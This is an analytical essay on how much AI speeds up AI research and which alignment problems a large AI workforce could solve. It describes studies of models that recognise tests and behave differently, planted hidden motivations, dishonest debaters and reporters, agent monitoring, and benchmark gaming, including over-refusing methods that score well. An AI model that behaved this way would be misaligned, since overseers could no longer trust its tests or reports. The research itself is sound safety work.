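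The system that Wen, Si and colleagues trained to predict research results did worse on unpublished ideas than on published ones, though it kept some of its skill. Researchers could look up the results of the unpublished ideas too, so the study did not test whether the skill carries over to work that nobody can check.

### Condensing the research

Reviewers could also read less. Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a small number of new papers that preserve as much of its findings as possible. A second agent reads only these papers and tries to predict the conclusions of the original studies. Developers can train the first agent using the accuracy of these predictions as its score. Human reviewers would then have less to check and fewer related results to combine. Developers could instead ask an agent to pick out the few most important existing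 papers, but people would have to trust its choice.

The proposal has no experimental results. Its main weakness is that the score measures whether the short version matches the long one, not whether either is true. If a thousand studies rely on a false assumption, a perfect summary will repeat their false conclusions. The summary might make the assumption easier to notice, since reviewers would have time to read it closely. But the agent writing the summary could also leave the assumption out because the second agent takes it for granted too.

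Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest to measure how well reviewers do with any of these methods. One team has an agent hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team looks for them with AI help. A developer could run this contest before relying on a large AI workforce. If the second team found 60 of 100 hidden errors, the developer would know that its reviewers can miss at least 40% of errors of that kind. The rate for ordinary AI research could be higher or lower, because the planted errors would include only mistakes that a person or agent knew how to make on purpose.

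## How much AI has sped up AI research, and whether safety research keeps pace

A plan to fit 30 years of alignment research into six months requires speeding it up by a factor of 60. Nobody has measured how much AI speeds up alignment research today. But in November 2026 METR published an outside estimate that one company is making its models more capable about twice as fast with AI. The same AI agents can do both kinds of research, so this estimate is the best available check on the calculated factors.

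### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, who interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

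The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The index has no natural unit, so these ratios assume that a point gained today represents as much progress as a point gained in 2024.

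METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

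Outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version of the August document Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible.

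Some readers doubt that AI is the main cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's scores show one similar speedup, in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

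That would also help explain the lower figure for all developers. METR agrees that other factors probably contributed in late 2025 but thinks AI explains most of the acceleration now, for reasons Anthropic redacted. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that the public data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic's large Mythos model arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate.

Even so, the result surprised some well-informed people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

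### How much faster the researchers must be working

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling in the pace of progress to estimate how much AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers. The speedup must have been much more than a factor of two, because the researchers' work is only one of the things that drive progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

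1. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute and on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. If algorithms had supplied half of past progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they had supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, partly because AI may not have caused the whole doubling.
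2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, and experimental computing power grows no faster than before, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of the labour. Two to three times the improvement then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to add more and more labour just to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the present is a factor of ten.

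The second step assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. If it is instead 0.7, the figure for manufacturing, the range of four to nine becomes roughly five to 26.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds up their work by a factor of about 12. Cotra uses a factor of ten to mean that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, which is worth more than giving each of them a team of ten. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a more precise definition, in which a company's AI gives a fourfold speedup if the company would be equally happy to have no AI but have staff who could do four hours of work in every hour. The post describes even a fourfold speedup from Mythos as very unlikely, so relying on staff estimates alone would be unwise.

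### What the laboratories report about themselves

In September, Anthropic published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rated how much of its AI research and development Claude does, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

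IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. The rise since February is probably real, but Claude graded its own contribution, which could bias the results. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research, since staff may hand over tasks that never took them long.

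OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most were using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. OpenAI does not expect research to speed up as much as this use has grown.

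Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher gets done. So at one company, eight times the code and perhaps ten times the labour came with about twice the progress. Estimates of how much AI labour will contribute to a safety plan should allow for a similar gap between labour and progress wherever the work depends on experiments.

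### OpenAI's pretraining loss

METR has also analysed data that OpenAI published in November. Before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it does so. OpenAI tested 13 of its models on code from its own codebase, held out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast.

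This does not show that AI made research seven times faster. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of human research all at once. The timing gives this explanation some support. In February 2026 Claude led less than 1% of the work at Anthropic, and if OpenAI was at a similar stage, AI probably did not cause the break, though it may have helped to keep the loss falling since.

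Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish report, says that two general capability indexes show no matching break. METR researchers hypothesize that this is because some models make better use of extra output tokens than others.

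### From a factor of two to a factor of fifty

At twice the normal speed, 30 years of research takes 15 years. The speedup could still grow from today's factor of two to 50, because people still did much of Anthropic's research. By Amdahl's law, the work can go at most twice as fast while people do half of it, and at most 50 times as fast once they do only 2%. Most of the gain comes at the end, when AI takes over the last few tasks. A company would measure a factor of two whether it was on its way to 50 or its automation had stalled halfway.

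METR's figure also applies to research that needs a lot of computing power. Under Cotra's square-root rule, improving algorithms 50 times as fast with the same experimental computing power would take 2,500 times the labour. Theoretical work on alignment needs few experiments, so it could speed up much more if AI is good at it and people can check the results.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff saw early signs that it soon might. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. A plan that needs a factor of 50 therefore depends on a degree of automation that nobody has yet observed.

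### When capabilities research speeds up more

Alignment researchers are working against a deadline that the same AI workforce can bring closer. Suppose that, at human speed, developers would take ten years to build a dangerously capable system and alignment researchers would take eight years to make it safe, finishing two years early.

Now suppose that AI makes capabilities research ten times faster and alignment research four times faster. The dangerous system is possible after one year, but alignment takes two. When the system arrives, the alignment researchers have done four years' worth of work, which is half of what they need. Their work has sped up fourfold, yet they get less done before the deadline than they would have without AI. In general:

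alignment work done by the deadline = *D* × *a* ÷ *c*

where *D* is the number of years to the dangerous system at human speed, *a* is the compression factor for alignment and *c* is the factor for capabilities. In the example this is 10 × 4 ÷ 10, or four years.

| | Capabilities factor | Alignment factor | Dangerous system possible after | Alignment finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI researchers | 1 | 1 | 10 years | 8 years |
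| Alignment speeds up less | 10 | 4 | 1 year | 2 years |
| Both speed up equally | 10 | 10 | 1 year | 9.6 months |
| Alignment speeds up less, with a one-year halt | 10 | 4 | 2 years | 2 years |

If AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally, say tenfold, the order in which they finish stays the same, but a two-year margin shrinks to less than two and a half months. Alignment research gains on capabilities research only if AI speeds it up more. Human reviewers, regulators and legislators do not work ten times faster, so they lose most of their time to respond.

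This changes if the developers halt capabilities research just before building the dangerous system and keep the AI workforce on alignment for a year. With a fourfold speedup, the AI workforce can do the missing four years of work in that time. The speedup is then very valuable, because people working alone would need the halt to last four years. Finnveden's cautious developers, who spend their lead on alignment, rely on such a halt.

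Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a way to build such halts into development. Each company would commit not to exceed a limit, based on pretraining loss and other measures, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss. A limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit was lifted.

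### Whether alignment will be the slower of the two

The best reason to expect AI to speed up capabilities research more than safety research is that capabilities results are easier to measure. Patel argues that AI is even better suited to capabilities research than to mathematics. Mathematicians want proofs partly because they help them understand concepts, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, and they can find out by trying it. Patel also reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas already in circulation. If many advances are like this, persistent agents that know the whole literature should find them quickly.

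The main reply is that much of alignment research takes the same skills as capabilities research. Cotton-Barratt argues that an agent that can design and run capabilities experiments can do the same for alignment, so automating capabilities research would also automate empirical alignment research. OpenAI says that its automated researcher could work on safety. Anthropic's August study, in which agents mitigated ten known alignment failures, is good evidence for this.

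But Cotton-Barratt's claim covers less of alignment research than it may seem to, because he counts designing benchmarks and other measures as conceptual work, even though it is often the hardest part of an experimental project. So empirical alignment research can keep pace only where someone has already decided what to measure. He concludes that people should put less effort into automating experiments, since that will happen anyway, and more into specifying what the experiments should measure.

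Conceptual alignment research is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt suggests collecting training data for it, building software that gets better conceptual work out of existing models, and creating benchmarks of conceptual skill. Automated capabilities researchers could then work on raising scores on these benchmarks, so some of the speedup in capabilities research would also speed up safety research. He admits that better conceptual research could also contribute to dangerous technologies, but thinks automating it would probably do more good than harm.

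Direct alignment work, as he calls it, is closer to engineering. It includes checking training data for material that would teach bad behaviour and watching a model while it trains. More copies can check more data, so this work can grow with the workforce. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents gives an idea of the scale. IT之家 reports that in August one system checked more than a billion agent decisions before the agents acted on them and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them.

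In the most ambitious form of direct work, a model would help align itself by considering each change to its values instead of having training impose it. This could use the model's full ability, so this work might speed up along with capabilities. But it works only if the model already cares enough about being aligned, which developers would find hard to confirm.

How much alignment research speeds up overall depends on its mix of tasks. Suppose that five-eighths of the work speeds up tenfold, like capabilities research, and the other three-eighths is conceptual work that speeds up only twofold. If the two parts must be done one after the other, alignment research as a whole goes 1 ÷ (0.625/10 + 0.375/2) = 4 times faster, as in the example above. Speeding up the non-conceptual work without limit would raise the overall speedup only to 5.3, while raising the conceptual speedup from twofold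 to fourfold would bring it to 6.4.

Nobody has an index of alignment that would allow a measurement like METR's, and building one may be getting harder. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two apart, often because the setting looks fake. Good scores on alignment tests may therefore be weaker evidence that a model is aligned.

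The effort that goes into capabilities and safety research would be easier to measure. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between the two, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic has published its own figures for one week in July. It warns that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so safety's share of computing power does not show its share of the work.

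## Applying the steps to five alignment problems

AI may speed up some kinds of alignment research far more than others, so anyone judging a plan has to look at the particular problems it must solve and can ask five questions about each, in order. Can the work be divided among many researchers? How much of it has to wait for experimental results? Does a workable approach already exist? Who picks the direction? Can anyone score the result? The amount of labour matters less here, because even the lowest count for one laboratory, 5,400 researcher-equivalents, is more than ten times the size of a human field of 500 people.

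### Reducing a known failure

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with the user even when the user is wrong. Benchmarks measure this, and published training methods reduce it. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents beat the best human idea within hours, but their best method closed only 26% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Larger teams of 12 agents also spent a week each on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten of the study's failures at the same time.

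The agents' success depended heavily on which techniques they could use. When they could choose any training examples but had to use ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy sample answers, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap. When they could also use self-distillation, a known technique that trains a model to match the output of a copy of itself, their best method closed 18.7%. The agents limited to ordinary fine-tuning came last even though they proposed more methods than any other team. Each condition had only one run, but the difference is large.

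### Explaining a model's internal computation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which calculations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained and that the most detailed ones require too many resources to use on the largest models. The field has no accepted standard for comparing explanations, and researchers still debate how much they help with safety.

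Many of these methods build a simpler model that imitates the original, then explain the simpler model. But two models can produce the same output by different steps, so the original may have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the simpler model.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer approach in which one copy of Claude puts an activation, the list of numbers inside the model at one moment, into words. A second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the words alone, and training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close. Researchers planted a hidden motivation in a model, and auditors with this tool found it 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, and each one takes hundreds of tokens to write.

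Interpretability work is easy to divide, since thousands of agents could each study a different part of a model. Checking their explanations is harder. Tan and colleagues found that agents were much better at finding features that respond to a concept than features that control the model's output. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that apparent agreement between agents' explanations and published human ones hid deeper problems with the scoring. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) mentions the danger that an agent may simply remember the published answer.

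### Making debate work

When two AI systems debate before a judge, a dishonest one can hide a false step among so many claims that its opponent cannot find it in a reasonable time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces rules that deal with this for arguments that don't depend too heavily on any single piece of evidence.

In their example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most published papers support it. An AI called Alice says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the assumption is actually unjustified, at most half of them do, so Alice has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If her opponent, Bob, checks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one she misreported. But if Alice claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single misreported paper would overturn her majority, and Bob's chance of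 finding it may be only 1 in 50. The rules therefore also let Bob win by showing that a small error would be enough to overturn her conclusion.

Suppose each claim rests on 99 others, for five levels, and Bob has a one in four chance of succeeding at each level. One debate then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, and 5,000 independent debates have a chance of over 99%. Checking everything would mean checking about 9.5 billion claims. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do fundamentally better if they use human judgement only to answer single questions. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those answers, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that people's answers can be systematically wrong on fuzzy tasks.

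Experiments on debate have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, but weaker AI judges showed no consistent gain. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of debater and judge models on code and logic puzzles. Debate helped in three pairs, in which the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A program could score every answer in these tests, so they don't show whether debate works on fuzzy tasks.

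### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report honestly anything it knows that its users cannot check. For example, a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts might learn to report whether the code is correct, or it might learn to report what the engineer would say. Both would score perfectly in training as long as the engineer is right. They differ only on flaws the engineer would miss, which is where people most need the model's help.

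Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about a model's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict, a model that earns the highest possible reward will always say what the evaluator believes.

The proof leaves some room for solutions, because it shows that training may produce a dishonest model but not how likely that is, and it does not cover feedback based on the model's activations. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under supervision of varying quality, in the hope that it will learn what an ideal evaluator would want. Researchers lack good ways to test such proposals. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues,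 2026) found that earlier test models fell short in several respects.

### Predicting whether safety training will hold

Before developers build or release a much more capable model, they need to know whether the training that makes today's models behave well will also work on it. Current evidence covers only small increases in size or capability. The methods in Chen and colleagues' study worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and Claude Sonnet 5 produced useful training data for a model only slightly more capable than itself.

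Friedl and colleagues proved that if two goals call for the same behaviour in every training situation, training may produce a model that pursues the wrong goal in new situations, with all its abilities intact. This helps explain why larger steps are risky, since a much more capable model is likely to face many situations that its training did not cover.

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. In an evaluation of destructive coding actions, Anthropic found signs in 16% of transcripts that Claude suspected a test, although Claude never said so. The figure was below 1% in real conversations. Developers therefore have to predict behaviour in situations that they cannot safely or convincingly stage.

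### The answers side by side

The ratings describe the state of each problem in late 2026.

| Problem | Does the work divide? | How much waits on experiments? | Is there a known approach? | Who picks the direction? | Can anyone score the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known failure | Well | Most of it, but tests are short | Yes | People choose the failure and benchmarks, agents the methods | Yes, with checks on new data |
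| Explaining internal computation | Well | Much of it, mostly in short tests | Partly | People | Partly |
| Making debate work | Experiments well, theory less well | Little of the theory, most of the rest | Partly | People | Yes where answers are known, no on fuzzy tasks |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Poorly, until someone has a good idea | Some | No | People | Only in models with planted secrets |
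| Predicting whether safety training will hold | Poorly | Much of it, including waits for new models | No | People | Only once the new model exists |

In every row, people still choose the research direction, at least by deciding what to measure, and Cotton-Barratt counts that decision as conceptual research. Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that is easiest to check, and these ratings suggest that this is the work on known failures and the mathematics of debate.

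### Two ratings that a critic might change

It is hard to decide whether anyone can score an explanation of a model's internal computation, but "partly" seems the fairest answer. Researchers can test some explanations by changing an activation and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. One could argue for "yes", because a computer can measure how well a description reconstructs an activation. But a description can contain false claims and still allow a good reconstruction, and several explanations may fit the same behaviour, so one could also argue for "no". If the answer is "yes", interpretability research suits a large AI workforce almost as well as sycophancy research does.

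A critic could also argue that the rating for a known approach to eliciting latent knowledge should be "partly" rather than "no", because developers need only a high chance of honesty and Anthropic's tool already reads some hidden motivations from activations. But the tool failed at least 85% of the time, on one model with one planted motivation. The critic's case would be much stronger if a method worked on new test models that someone else had trained to resist it. Thousands of agents could then refine the method, so the rating for how well the work divides would rise too.

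### An estimate for the easiest problem

Suppose a developer has six months and wants a method for reducing sycophancy that beats existing ones and still works on a larger model. The inputs are:

- People spend 21 days choosing the benchmarks and, at the end, testing the winning method. This is a guess.
- Five agents try 150 methods in 48 hours, roughly as in Chen and colleagues' study.
- A human team of five would also try 150 methods and spend two working days on each. This is another guess.

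The human team needs 60 working days, or 84 calendar days, to try the methods. The other 21 days bring its total to 105. The agents and their human colleagues finish in 23 days, so the compression factor is about 4.6.

Adding agents would hardly help. With ten times as many and a λ of 0.5, the search would take 15 hours instead of 48, and the factor would rise only to 4.9. If people spent half as long on benchmarks and testing for both teams, the factor would rise to about 7.6. The factor depends even more on the guess about how many attempts the human team needs. If good research taste let people find an equally good method after 30 attempts, the factor would be only 1.6. But the agents would still finish in 23 days, so the answer to the developer's question would still be yes.

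The answer depends most on how much of the gap the developer needs to close. If the target is 90%, the answer becomes no, because the best method so far closed 26%. Longer tests could also change the answer to no. The agents test the 150 methods in 30 rounds of five, so they would miss the deadline if each round took more than about five days. Rounds could take that long when the tests look for failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days.

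### An estimate for the hardest problem

Now suppose the developer has six months to find a reliable way of predicting whether safety training will hold in a much more capable model. These inputs are much less certain:

- A field of 500 people would need 30 years, with 20 for theory and judgement and 10 for experiments on existing models. Nobody knows the true figure.
- The AI workforce is equivalent to 100,000 researchers, in the form of 20,000 who each work five times as fast as a person. All of them work on this problem.
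- λ is 0.2 for theory, because theory divides poorly.
- Experiments go ten times faster, which is the top of the range suggested earlier for a fixed number of chips.
- The final test needs one new model, which takes three months to train, and people need a month to review the result.

The workforce has 40 times as many researchers as the human field, so theory speeds up by a factor of 5 × 40^0.2, or about 10.5, and takes 1.9 years instead of 20. Experiments take one year instead of ten. With four months for the final test and review, the project takes about 3.2 years, a compression factor of about nine, and misses the deadline by nearly three years. Meeting the deadline would leave only two months for research before the final test and review, enough to complete about 1.7 of the 30 years of work.

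A more optimistic λ of 0.5 would cut the whole project to about two years. Even with unlimited thinking, the experiments would still take a year at the assumed speed. If the deadline is fixed, the amount of research left is the only input that could change the conclusion on its own. The workforce could finish in time if people were already within about 1.7 years of an answer. Someone who believes in the six-month plan should therefore be able to describe an approach that is this close to working.

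The estimate is also optimistic because it assumes testing one new model is enough to confirm the theory. If a worthless theory has a 50% chance of correctly predicting whether safety training will hold, one correct prediction only doubles the odds that the theory is sound. Hundreds of supporting studies might add little if they share an assumption.

### Signs of volume without progress

A large AI workforce will produce many papers whether or not it is solving the problem. One sign that it isn't is a gain that disappears on a different test. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 71% of the gap there but only 2% on a second benchmark, and it made the model worse on a third. They repeated the experiment with three teams working on jailbreaks, each with its own benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods. Each team improved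 its own score, but its winning method had almost no effect on average on the other measures.

A method may also raise its score by making the model worse in another way. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, while methods that passed a check for such refusals closed only 29%. A programme without this check would have rewarded the worse methods.

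Among the top methods, higher scores may also stop corresponding to safer behaviour. Chen and colleagues had an AI auditor test some of their agents' methods for reducing deception. The auditor rated the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The top-scoring method got 5.7, which was worse than the 5.4 for a method from the middle of the ranking. On prompt injection, the middle method produced an improvement of 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the top one. They tested only four methods for each of the two failures, so they treat this as an open question. A developer could run the same comparison regularly and stop rewarding higher scores once the audits no longer improve.

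Thousands of papers may also contain only a few ideas. In another jailbreak experiment, Chen and colleagues started five agents from five different human ideas. At first the agents' methods were about as varied as if they had used four approaches equally often, but in the second half of the run they had nearly converged on one. Convergence is harmless when the approach works, but it is a bad sign when progress has stalled.

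For the hardest problem, the strongest sign of a lack of progress is that benchmark scores keep rising while predictions about new models keep failing. Before each new model finishes training, the AI workforce can record how often it expects the model to deceive users, cheat on tasks or hide what it knows. People can then check whether those predictions are more accurate than assuming the new model will behave like the last one. If they still aren't after the workforce has published thousands more papers, those papers have not improved its ability to predict what the next model will do.
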